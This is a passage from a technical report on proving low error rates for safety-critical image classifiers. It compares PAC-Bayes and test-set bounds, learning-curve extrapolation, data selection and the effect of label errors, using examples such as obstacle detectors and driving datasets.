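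Bazinet and colleagues dispute the method because the theorem requires regions chosen independently of the training data, but the earlier version of the paper formed them by grouping the training images. With random regions, they found only vacuous bounds. With regions based on separate images, they obtained bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error rate of guessing. The revised paper uses random regions or regions based on separate images for most of its results. Its bounds can be lower because the penalty shrinks as the data grow, and ImageNet has over 20 times as many training images as MNIST or CIFAR-10.

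A more basic fault is that the theorem cannot be correct as stated. With random regions, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. A program that memorised the label of every training photograph and gave a wrong answer for any other would have a training error of zero and a true error close to 100%, but the formula would give it an upper bound of 36.65%. The proof wrongly treats the training images as fresh random draws even after the network has been fitted to them. The formula would be valid for a network chosen without those images, but then they would be a test set, and the binomial bound would be far lower.

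Because the penalty is constant, Than and Phan's bound correlates with the test error exactly as well as the training error does, at 0.7899 among their networks. The network with the lowest bound has a test error of 20.3%, which is higher than that of 18 of the other networks. Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.99 for another version of their bound, but they estimated that version from labelled validation images, which already give the test error.

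Vashishtha puts the prior on the distribution of the data instead of on the network's settings. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard way to assign probabilities to whole distributions. The penalty then depends on how many training images fall into each of 256 cells, not on the number of settings. For three convolutional networks on MNIST, the calculated bounds are 8.8% to 9.4%, with a stated confidence of 95%, while the test errors are 0.8% to 1.0%.

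Here, too, the penalty is the same for every network, at 8.7 points, so a program that had memorised the 60,000 digits would receive an upper bound of 8.7%. The proof requires the full divergence between the two distributions of data. Vashishtha notes that this is the highest value over all ways of dividing the images into cells, but the calculation uses only one. Finer cells give a higher penalty, and with the spread-out prior in these experiments, the penalty grows without limit as the cells shrink around single training images. A correct calculation would therefore give a vacuous bound.

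### Bounds for single inputs

An engineer may prefer a bound on the error for a particular image to one on the average error, because it would show when the network's answer is unreliable. Such a bound can use the labels of similar training images, but only with an assumption about how quickly the correct answer can change between images.

Suppose that the probability of an obstacle changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between images. If *k* training images lie within a distance *r* of the new one and none of them shows an obstacle, the probability that the new image shows one is at most about

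3/*k* + *Lr*

with 95% confidence. If the network's answer is "no obstacle", this is also an upper bound on its probability of being wrong.

Bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁴ takes at least 30,000 training images close to the new one. If railway scenes fell into 1,000 distinct kinds, covering them all would take 30 million images, compared with 30,000 test images for a bound on the average error. The value of *L* is an assumption that no finite set of examples can confirm. Distance between camera images is also a poor measure of similarity, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. Many new images would have no training images close to them, so their bound would be 100%. That bound could still be useful in a system that can hand such images to a person.

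### How the published bounds compare

For each published result, the last column of the table gives the upper bound one would get at the same confidence by just counting errors on the benchmark's test images.

| Method | Data and network | Test error | Published bound | Confidence | Test-set bound (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes (García-Pérez and colleagues) | MNIST, three layers | 16.3% | 33.5% | 97.5% | 17.0% |
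| PAC-Bayes (García-Pérez and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, four layers | not reported | 73.8% | 97.5% | – |
| Surrogate from a random subset (Bazinet and colleagues) | MNIST, convolutional | 0.5% | 1.8% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Surrogate with model compression (Bazinet and colleagues) | MNIST, convolutional | 0.5% | 3.5% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Surrogate with PAC-Bayes (Bazinet and colleagues) | MNIST, convolutional | 0.5% | 4.8% | 99% | 0.7% |
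| Surrogate from a random subset (Bazinet and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Surrogate with PAC-Bayes (Bazinet and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5.8% | 28.1% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Surrogate with model compression (Bazinet and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 5.8% | 35.1% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Partition (Than and Phan) | ImageNet, ViT L/16 | 20.3% | 30.0–40.1%, not valid | 95% | 20.6% |
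| Dirichlet process (Vashishtha) | MNIST, 4.2 million settings | 0.8% | 8.8%, not valid | 95% | 1.0% |

The test-set bound is lower in every row that allows a comparison. Among the valid results, the training-set bound is about two to seven times as high. The gap would widen at the error rates that safety-critical systems require, because a test-set bound falls towards zero as the network improves, while a training-set bound cannot fall below its penalty.

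### Learning the prior from part of the data

The most successful PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior centred on a network that is already good. The developers train this network on one part of the data, then continue training it on the rest. The second stage changes the network little, so the penalty is small. The bound stays valid if *n* counts only the examples that had no influence on the prior.

Experiments by Bazinet and colleagues contradict Vashishtha's claim that such bounds are vacuous for networks with more than a million settings. For a ResNet18, which has about 11 million settings, the researchers learned the prior from 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The penalty was only 1.6 nats, and the upper bound on the surrogate's own error was 14.0%, against a test error of 11.3%.

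A penalty this small means that the final network is almost the same as the prior, so the remaining images serve mainly as a test set. García-Pérez and colleagues leave out data-dependent priors for this reason. They regard the method on CIFAR-10 as equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. They also note that the extra training did not improve performance in the work of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

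After the other splits, between about 11,000 and 14,000 images remained for the bound. Testing the prior network directly on those images would have given a tighter upper bound. If that network also had an error of 11.3%, counting its mistakes would give an upper bound of about 12% with 99% confidence, instead of 14.0%.

The relative difference is larger when the network makes no errors. With 10,000 remaining examples and 95% confidence, the plain bound is 3.0/*n*. The PAC-Bayes bound is (1.6 + 8.3)/*n*, or 9.9/*n*, where 8.3 is ln(2√*n*/δ). The extra training is worthwhile only if it reduces the true error by more than the difference between the bounds, about 0.07 percentage points. That may be possible if the network is still improving quickly on the task, but a network that has almost stopped learning gains nothing.

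### Using the same examples as a test set

A team with the 5 × 10⁹ examples from the PAC-Bayes calculation could hold out 3 million of them, or 0.06%, with almost no effect on training. If the network made no errors on the held-out examples, its error rate would have the same upper bound of 10⁻⁶.

Holding out test data is also the better choice with ordinary datasets. Suppose a team has 60,000 labelled images, and a network trained on all of them has a true error of 1%. If halving the error takes four times the data, holding out a tenth of the images raises the error to about 1.05%. The network would typically make about 63 errors on the 6,000 held-out images, which gives an upper bound of 1.3% on its true error with 95% confidence. None of the valid bounds in the table is that low without test data, although some of those networks have a true error well below 1%.

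Training-set bounds are most useful when the dataset is very small, because training then needs every example and a small test set gives a high bound. With 100 examples, holding out 20 and finding no errors gives an upper bound of 14%. A PAC-Bayes bound from all 100 could be lower, but only if the training error were zero and the penalty were less than 9 nats. At 2.5 nats per setting, that allows three settings. A simple formula based on a few measurements might have that few, but a neural network trained on images would need a prior that already contained nearly everything it had to learn. Developers could get such a prior from a network trained on other data, but they could then test that network on all 100 examples. If it made no errors, its upper bound would be 3%.

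## Estimating how much training data would lower the error

Kaindl and Kramer propose that developers keep adding training data until the upper bound on the error is low enough. This process ends only if the new data bring the true error below the required rate. Before they start, developers need to estimate how fast the error will fall as the training set grows, and at what level it will stop falling.

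Kaindl and Kramer want the new data to include edge cases and near misses, but warn that including them may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. A test-set bound, unlike a training-set bound, doesn't depend on that assumption, so developers who use held-out data can train on any mix of images, provided that the test images remain a random sample from the conditions of use.

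### The learning curve

For many networks, the error falls with the number of training examples, *n*, roughly as

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*) + *c*.

The factor *a* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *b* determines how quickly more data lower the error. The constant *c* is the error rate at which the curve flattens, for instance because some labels are wrong or some images do not show enough to determine the answer. Kaindl and Kramer's loop never ends if *c* is above the required error rate. Even if *c* is below it, the loop may need more images than anyone could collect before it ends.

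The error begins to follow a power law only above some minimum amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on fewer than about 25 photographs per ImageNet category did little better than guessing. A pilot study that uses too little data can therefore miss the power law.

### Fitting the curve from a few training runs

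Hestness and colleagues shuffle the training set and take subsets that roughly double in size, until the largest has 100 to 1,000 times as many examples as the smallest. They train networks on each subset and measure every network's error on the same separate images. They also search for the best network size for each subset, because a small network stops improving once the data exceed what it can represent.

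Suppose an obstacle detector gives these results:

| Training images | Error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.0% |
| 2,000 | 6.5% |
| 4,000 | 5.3% |
| 8,000 | 4.3% |

If *c* is zero, the exponent follows from the first and last rows:

*b* = ln(8.0/4.3) / ln(8,000/1,000) = 0.30.

The first row then gives *a* = 0.08 × 1,000^0.3, or about 0.64. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of images needed for any target error *e*:

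*n* = (*a*/(*e* − *c*))^(1/*b*).

For an error of 1%, this comes to about a million images.

The same four results also fit a curve with *b* = 0.36 and *c* = 1%, to within about 0.05 percentage points. On that curve the error stays above 1% however many images the developers add. Testing on 10,000 images could not distinguish the two curves, because at an error of 5% the measured error typically varies by 0.2 points. Short pilot studies therefore give little information about *c*, which determines whether a very low error is possible.

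The exponent also depends on how developers choose the network. For translation from German to English, Hestness and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two networks of fixed size, using a formula that included a constant. When they used the best network size for each amount of data and left the constant out, the exponent was 0.128. An exponent is meaningful only with the formula and the choice of networks used to obtain it.

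### How much data each reduction takes

If *c* is negligible, cutting the error by a factor of *k* takes *k*^(1/*b*) times as much data.

| Exponent *b* | Half the error | A tenth of the error | From 1% to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the data | 10 times | 10⁴ times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10⁸ times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times | 2 × 10¹³ times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |

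The example detector, with an exponent of 0.3, would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ training images to reach an error of 10⁻⁶. A million cars that each recorded ten images a second, day and night, would take about 68,000 years to collect them. Showing that the error is 10⁻⁶ would take only 3 million test images without a mistake. At very low error rates, enough training data can be much harder to collect than enough test data.

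*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest labelled collections of driving data, which belongs to Waymo. It covers 169,000 hours of driving, with 47.2 billion camera images and 431 billion boxes drawn around objects. The largest earlier collection listed in the paper has 2.7 million images. Waymo's images come from 59 million short stretches of driving, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The example detector's curve would give an error of about 0.3% if each stretch were counted as one image, and about 0.04% if all 47.2 billion images were independent and correctly labelled.

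More modest targets are realistic. Pai's sign detector may miss up to 12.4% of single images. With a scaling exponent of 0.3, a network that misses 20% could get to 10% with ten times the data, so a team with 20,000 labelled signs would need 200,000.

The exponent also affects how many errors developers should plan for the test to allow. To have an 80% chance of passing, a network must have one-thirteenth of the permitted error rate if the test allows no errors, but only half the permitted rate if it allows ten. At an exponent of 0.3, the network for the stricter test needs about 500 times as much training data, while the test that allows ten errors needs less than six times as many test images. Collecting the extra test images would then cost much less than collecting the extra training data.

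### Exponents measured on real tasks

Statistical theory usually gives an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues found lower values in practice, mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, across translation, language, speech and images. On ImageNet, the exponent was 0.309 when the network had one guess per photograph and 0.488 when it had five. Cutting the error tenfold would take about 1,700 times the data with one guess and 110 times with five.

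The ImageNet curve followed a power law from about 25 to 800 photographs per category. With an exponent of 0.309, the error falls to about a third of its starting value over that 32-fold range. Using the exponent to plan a reduction from 1% to 10⁻⁶ means extrapolating from a threefold drop in error to a further 10,000-fold drop.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. However, Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022), in *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, found that on handwritten digits the exponent rose with the number of layers when the network was trained on each example only once. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, replaced an image network with one about twice as large and reached the same accuracy with 3,000 hours of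 driving data instead of 8,192.

Naumann and colleagues trained networks to plan a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images. The measure closest to a classification error is the share of planned paths that end more than two metres from where the human driver went. As training data increases, this share falls with an exponent of 0.40, which is steeper than the ImageNet curve, but it levels off at a high constant. With 8,192 hours of data, the share was about 40% of its value at 16 hours, and the fitted curve never goes below 35%. Reducing the average distance between the planned and actual end points by 5% would take another 273,000 hours of driving, and the fitted constants imply that even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7%.

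Part of such a constant may come from the network rather than the task, and the total error alone does not show how much. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts by generating artificial images of animal faces from a mathematical model, so they could calculate the exact probability of each label. They then measured how far a network's probabilities were from the correct ones. This gap kept shrinking as a power law even when the total loss seemed to have stopped falling. More data may therefore still help when the loss curve is flat, although the remaining gains may be small. The exponents for five networks ranged from 0.03 to 0.135. For another network, ResNet-18, the gap fell from 0.160 to 0.026 as the data grew 400-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.3. Because the exponents varied this much on one simple task, developers have reason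 to measure the exponent for the network they intend to use.

Medical results vary just as much. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) gives exponents for six combinations of body region and scan type, from 0.17 for one kind of brain scan to 0.47 for scans of the head and neck. These exponents describe how the training loss falls with more computation, and only indirectly how it falls with more data. Dividing the computation better among the regions raised the mean exponent from 0.325 to 0.425.

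| Study | What the researchers measured | Range of training | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | 25 to 800 per category | 0.31 |
| Hestness and colleagues | The same, with five guesses | 25 to 800 per category | 0.49 |
| Naumann and colleagues | Planned paths that end over 2 m off | 16 to 8,192 hours | 0.40, with a high constant |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Gap to the correct probabilities, generated animal faces | 100 to 10,000 images | 0.03 to 0.135 |
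| Khorasani and colleagues | The same, generated ImageNet pictures (four networks) | up to 45,000 images | 0.003 to 0.027 |
| *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* | Loss on six kinds of scan | growing computation | 0.17 to 0.47 |

Some published exponents are too unreliable to use. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports an exponent of 10.1 for the effect of pretraining data on CIFAR-10 error. In a plain power law, doubling the data would divide the error by more than 1,000. The paper suggests that CIFAR-10's small images and few classes may explain the figure, but an unstable fit seems more likely.

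Other tasks may not follow a power law. Li and colleagues trained networks of up to about 500 million parameters on 3.2 to 51.2 million driving examples. More data always lowered the loss, but by less and less, and the curves bent away from the straight line that a power law would give. They attribute this to errors in the machine-made labels and to the similarity of most driving, even between separate journeys.

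### How far extrapolations miss

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) simulated a loop much like Kaindl and Kramer's on seven image tasks, including classification and the detection of objects in street scenes. Their loop uses a target accuracy instead of an upper bound. Developers fit a curve to at most ten results from small subsets, collect as many examples as the curve predicts they need, retrain, and repeat for up to five rounds.

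A small mistake in the predicted accuracy led to a large mistake in the amount of data. On ImageNet, reaching 67% accuracy took 900,000 photographs. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 photographs predicted the accuracy at that size to within 1% to 6%, but misestimated the data needed by 120,000 to 310,000 photographs. This happens because learning curves are nearly flat where developers use them. Misjudging the error by 10% changes the estimate of *n* by 37% at an exponent of 0.3, and by a factor of 2.6 at an exponent of 0.1.

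Power laws fitted to small samples were usually too optimistic about how much data was needed. Starting from a tenth of ImageNet, a single round of collection could stop at 43% of the necessary data, while five rounds reached at least 85%. Mahmood and colleagues then aimed for a target slightly above the real one, tuning the difference on CIFAR-10. With this correction and five rounds, the three optimistic formulas they studied led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the necessary data. With a single round, the correction could lead to collecting far too much, about 25 times the necessary data on one street-scene task.

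A formula that predicted accuracy well did not always give a good estimate of the data needed. A formula based on the arctangent predicted ImageNet accuracy from a tenth of the photographs with the smallest errors, but it would have led developers to collect 4.5 million photographs instead of 900,000. Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting several formulas and using the lowest and highest estimates as a range. For classification, the range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time, which is good enough for a budget but well below the confidence that a safety argument needs.

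Naumann and colleagues also underestimated the data needed in some cases when they extrapolated from driving data. They fitted curves to results from up to 2,048 hours and used them to estimate how much data would match the accuracy they later measured at 8,192 hours. The estimates were too low for all driving together (4,793 hours) and for turns (2,789), but too high for lane changes (10,000).

Later methods put a range around the predicted curve. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) models the uncertainty in the accuracy a larger dataset would give, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also takes a Bayesian approach. The range shows developers how uncertain a forecast is, but it is reliable only if the true curve resembles those the method allows for. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning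 curves, illustrates that such curves are less well behaved than researchers had thought.

Recent forecasts can come within a fraction of a percentage point of the measured accuracy, but that is still too imprecise for some safety-critical uses. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) fitted curves to small training runs and checked them on larger ones. Predictions from two standard formulas were off by less than 0.2 percentage points on average for accuracy on Waymo's driving images, and by about 4 points for ImageNet. If a detector may miss only one obstacle in 10,000, its allowed error is 0.01%, and an uncertainty of 0.2 points is twenty times that.

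Uncertainty in the exponent matters most over long extrapolations. If developers know only that *b* lies between 0.27 and 0.33, reducing the error from 1% to 10⁻⁶ takes between 10¹² and 6 × 10¹⁴ times the data, a 500-fold range. Halving the error takes between 8 and 13 times the data. Fitted curves are therefore useful for planning the next round of collection, but not for predicting when a classifier will reach an error of 10⁻⁶.

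### Pretrained networks

Developers now rarely train a classifier from scratch. They often start with a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, and add a small classifier trained on their own labels. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) measured how much this reduces the number of labels needed to detect 21 findings on chest X-rays. They compared ResNet-50, pretrained on ordinary photographs, with networks pretrained on about a million medical images, and trained only the final layer of each.

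The target was an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which means that the classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random healthy one 90% of the time. Curves fitted to results from at most 50 positive cases implied that, for 16 of the 21 findings, ResNet-50 would need over a million positive cases or could never reach the target. The best medical network would need fewer than 300 for 16 of the 20 findings with a result. For tears in the aorta, it would need 18, compared with more than a million for ResNet-50, but it would need more than a million for broken collarbones.

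These counts are extrapolations, and some look optimistic. The fit for collapsed lung tissue predicts that 67 cases would be enough for 0.90, but the network scored only 0.81 with all the available training cases. A classifier that reaches 0.90 also still ranks one pair in ten wrongly, which is far from the error rates of protective systems.

Pretraining a network helps much more than enlarging its pretraining set. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), Ilse, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic continued to pretrain two medical networks on 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays, while keeping the number of labels for the final classifier the same. They scored the networks by average precision, which is high when a classifier finds most of the diseased patients with few false alarms. With *n* X-rays, the score grew in proportion to *n*^0.012 for one network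 and *n*^0.004 for the other. With all 3.5 million, the better network's average score rose from 50.3% to 52.8%. The gain was larger for some findings, such as broken ribs, where the score rose from 45.1% to 51.8%. On X-rays from a different source, the other network's score fell from 60.2% to 57.7%.

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to reach moderate error rates, but none of these results shows that it makes the curve steeper at low error rates. Even if pretraining cut the required number of labels 10,000-fold at every error rate, the example detector would need 2 × 10¹⁵ labelled images to reach an error rate of 10⁻⁶.

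### Selecting informative examples

Most new images resemble ones that the network already classifies correctly, so training on them lowers the error only a little. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether developers could make the error fall faster than a power law by keeping only the informative examples. They note that cutting an error from 3% to 2% may take ten times as much randomly chosen data, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.18.

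The theory concerns a perceptron, a very simple classifier that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. A rough first version ranks the examples by their distance from its boundary, and the closest count as the hardest. Training on the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful, but the easiest are better when data is scarce, because the classifier must learn the general pattern before it can benefit from exceptions. If developers always keep the same share of examples as the collection grows, the error first falls exponentially and then returns to the ordinary power law. To keep the faster rate, they must discard a growing share.

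Sorscher and colleagues found signs of this faster improvement in image networks on three ordinary benchmarks: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs. A test set of 10,000 images, such as CIFAR-10's, is too small to show whether a trend continues below an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The exponential rate also applies only to the number of examples kept for training, so developers who keep one image in a thousand must still collect all thousand. The method reduces labelling only if they can rank the images without labels. Sorscher and colleagues developed such a ranking, and on ImageNet it performed about as well as the best rankings that use labels.

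Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, replied that the approach fails when most of the data is discarded, which is when it would have to work. They study methods that score each example and keep those with the best scores. When such methods keep 30% of the data or less, most do worse than random selection. Ayed and Hayou prove that selection changes the distribution the network learns from, so the error can remain too high even with unlimited data. Mixing in some random examples, such as one in ten, reduced the problem in simple experiments and gave promising results on images. Ayed and Hayou do not claim that this correction reliably beats random selection or the power law.

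Ranking images by difficulty has another weakness in safety work, because the hardest images include mislabeled and ambiguous ones, and training on more of those does not help. Khorasani and colleagues knew the exact label probabilities, so they could separate informative images from ambiguous ones, which made learning more efficient. Developers working with real photographs have to estimate those probabilities.

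### Collecting rare cases

Rare situations may explain why learning curves follow a power law in the first place. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that has to master many separate situations. In a simple version, the network handles a situation correctly once it has seen one example of it. If situation *k* has probability *pₖ*, then after *n* random examples the expected error is about

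Σ *pₖ* e^(−*pₖn*), summed over all situations.

With *K* equally common situations, this becomes e^(−*n*/*K*), which falls exponentially as *n* grows. For 1,000 situations, reaching an error of 1% takes 4,600 examples, and reaching 10⁻⁶ takes 13,800, only three times as many. But if a few situations are common and many others are increasingly rare, the error falls only as a power law, because most new examples show situations the network has already learned.

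Companies with large fleets try to avoid this by searching their recordings for rare situations. Suppose one image in a million shows a pedestrian in heavy snow, and the developers want 1,000 such images. With random sampling, people would have to label a billion images. A rough automatic filter that passes one image in 1,000 and catches 90% of these pedestrians reduces the number to label to about 1.1 million. But the cars must still record slightly more than a billion images, because the filter can only select from what they have recorded.

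The simple model also gives a limit on how much filtering can reduce labelling. If the exponent is 0.3, lowering the error from 1% to 10⁻⁶ means mastering about 2 × 10⁹ times as many situations. With a perfect filter, which picked exactly one example of each situation, this would take 2 × 10⁹ times as many labels instead of 2 × 10¹³ times. The filter would therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of 10,000, but collecting the examples would still take the same amount of driving.

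Measurements support the basic idea at ordinary error rates. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios improved a driving network more than adding random ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). In the data of Naumann and colleagues, 92% of the driving was lane keeping and only 3% was lane changing, so the average error mostly reflected lane keeping. They recommend collecting data for particular manoeuvres. Neither result concerns error rates near 10⁻⁴.

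A filter works best for situations that people have anticipated. A filter that selects images the network classifies with low confidence can also find unanticipated situations, but it misses images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, such as a fallen tree classified as a shadow.

### Synthetic images and machine-made labels

Developers can use a simulator or an image generator to produce any number of correctly labelled images of a fallen tree, in any light, instead of waiting for a fleet of vehicles to encounter one. These images lower the error on real images only to the extent that they resemble what the camera will record. As developers add more of them, the error on real images therefore levels off at a value that depends on the mismatch. Developers must also know that fallen trees matter before they can generate images of them.

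Networks can learn slowly even with an unlimited supply of perfectly labelled images. Khorasani and colleagues fitted their generator to about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then trained five networks on 50,000 generated images. The best possible classifier would misclassify 0.23% of such images, but the networks misclassified 2% to 3%, roughly ten times as many. The test images came from the same generator, so the networks could have done worse on real photographs.

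Moving between real and simulated images can also hide progress. On recordings of real roads, the path-planning networks of Naumann and colleagues kept improving up to 8,192 hours of training data. When the networks steered a simulated car, they stopped improving after 256 hours and left the drivable area about once per kilometre. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help. The researchers think part of the problem is that once the simulated car drifts off course, the network's input includes views that never occur in recordings of careful human driving.

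Machine-made labels have produced the strongest results so far, because they let developers use real images that nobody has time to label. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that outlining ten cars in each of 100,000 images takes 170 to 460 days of continuous work. Li and colleagues had people label 600,000 stretches of driving and trained a network on human labels to label tens of millions more. Unlike a detector in a moving car, that network had access to the frames both before and after each moment, so it could recognise a pedestrian who was briefly hidden. They trained a detector first on the machine-made labels and then on the human ones, and it set a new record on Waymo's public benchmark. Several earlier detectors had scored only 58 to 70 out of 100 on the benchmark's harder level, so the record is in a range where mistakes are still common.

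A detector trained this way also learns the labelling network's mistakes. If that network never marks people lying on the road, each additional million images it labels will train the detector to ignore them, and only labels from another source can correct the error.

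## Checking labels, ambiguous inputs and changed conditions

The formula for the upper bound still gives a number when the labels in a test set are wrong, its images depend on one another, or the conditions of use change, but that number is not a valid bound. Testing on more images of the same kind makes it more precise but does not fix the problem. More training data also cannot remove the errors on images that are truly ambiguous.

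### Wrong labels in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a network's predictions. Five people then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they judged only a sample. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the average label error rate was at least 3.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

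Audits of every example have since found more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the 2021 figure. One image in three shows objects from several categories, but the original format allows only one label per image. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard benchmark for sorting documents by type and found errors in 10.5% of the labels, from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. About half of the pages with errors fit none of the 16 categories.

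For an obstacle detector, the most common label error is an object that nobody marked. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search four image collections again for every visible object. In Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, 11.1% of the objects had no label. In KITTI, another driving dataset, the figure was 41.5%, but this includes objects in regions that the original labels marked as irrelevant. The researchers also counted only the missing objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose category was at least 80% certain from the annotators' answers. These came to 3.6% of the original number of labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI.

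| Data | Content | Wrong or missing labels | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | at least 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | at least 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | about 10% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP | Scanned documents | 10.5% | Larson and Leach |
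| Cityscapes | Objects in street scenes | 11.1% missing | Penquitt and colleagues |
| KITTI | Objects in street scenes | 41.5% missing, including skipped regions | Penquitt and colleagues |

### How label errors change the bound

Suppose a team wants to show that a detector's error is at most 10⁻⁶. It collects 3 million test images, but 0.1% of the labels are wrong at random. Even a perfect detector would disagree with about 3,000 labels, which gives an upper bound on its error of 0.103%, about a thousand times the target. More images would only bring the bound closer to 0.1%.

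Subtracting the expected number of label errors does not solve the problem, because the actual number varies by chance by about 55 in either direction, while a detector exactly at the limit adds only three errors of its own. To detect such a low error rate, the team would need about 2.7 billion images and would have to know the label error rate to within much less than one in a million.

Rechecking only the 3,000 images on which the detector and the label disagree takes much less time, about 50 hours at a minute each. If every disagreement is a label error, no known detector errors remain, and the bound falls to 10⁻⁶. This check misses a detector error only if the label on the same image is wrong in the same way, which happens for one detector error in a thousand if the label errors are random.

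Real label errors follow patterns. Of the 3,878 "letters" that Larson and Leach moved to another category, 84% were memos. A network trained on such labels learns the same mistakes, and a test with the same label errors counts them as correct. The best published error on this benchmark is 1.2%, but 3.8% of the pages in the collection belong in a different category from the one they are labelled with. If the test pages are typical of the collection, that network repeated the wrong label on at least 2.6% of them, so its true error is more than twice the reported one. Label errors can therefore make an upper bound too low as well as too high. Similarly, if both the labeller and the detector miss a person in dark clothing, the test counts the detector's answer as correct.

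If the label errors may not be random, the team must also recheck 3 million images on which the detector and the label agree, and find none where both are wrong. The same requirement applies to machine labels. The checkers must not make the same mistakes as the original labellers.

Label errors are also common in sets of difficult images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 36 networks on ImageNet-Hard, a set built from images that earlier networks got wrong. The networks classified 22% of the images correctly, and 48% of their apparent errors were on images with wrong labels. A test built from a detector's past failures is therefore likely to contain many wrong labels.

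### What relabelling achieves and costs

The RVL-CDIP audit took seven student volunteers about two years. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated an error rate of 8.1% from 1,000 pages per category, while the full review found 9.0% by the same definition. They suspect that people notice some mistakes only after seeing a whole category. They then corrected the labels and the benchmark's other defects and retrained 13 models, which were 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than before.

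Volkov and colleagues also used seven annotators, and had to revise the category definitions repeatedly as unexpected cases came up. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. The researchers conclude that people and models together label better than either alone, and that one pass of labelling is not enough. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 opinions on the category of each object. Their new labels still miss 3.8% of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI, far too many to support a claimed miss rate of 10⁻⁴.

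If labellers made independent mistakes on one image in 1,000, a majority of three would be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million. But people tend to mislabel the same images, such as those with small or half-hidden objects. Northcutt and colleagues found corrections that were wrong even though all five reviewers had agreed on them. At ten seconds per label, five labels for each of 3 million images would take about 42,000 hours.

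Measuring the label error rate takes far less work than correcting the labels. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Because errors clustered at particular camera stations, they had experts focus on the groups of records with the most uncertain labels. Their method typically needed 603 expert reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. With an estimate that precise, a team can judge whether its labels are good or bad, but not whether they can support a bound of 10⁻⁴.

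Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by getting the correct label from something other than the image. If they place a dummy on a test track themselves, they know it is there, however hard it is to see.

### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the error that remains for any classifier because the input does not determine the correct label. Statisticians call it the Bayes error. If P(*k*|*x*) is the probability that category *k* is correct for input *x*, the best possible classifier always chooses the most probable category, and its error is

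irreducible error = average over all inputs *x* of [1 − max P(*k*|*x*)].

Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a dark shape on the track at dusk, and one such shape in ten is a person. The answer with the lowest error is "no person", which is wrong for 10% of these images, so the irreducible error is 10⁻⁴. This limit applies to misses and false alarms combined. A detector that raises an alarm at every such shape misses nobody, but nine in ten of these alarms are false.

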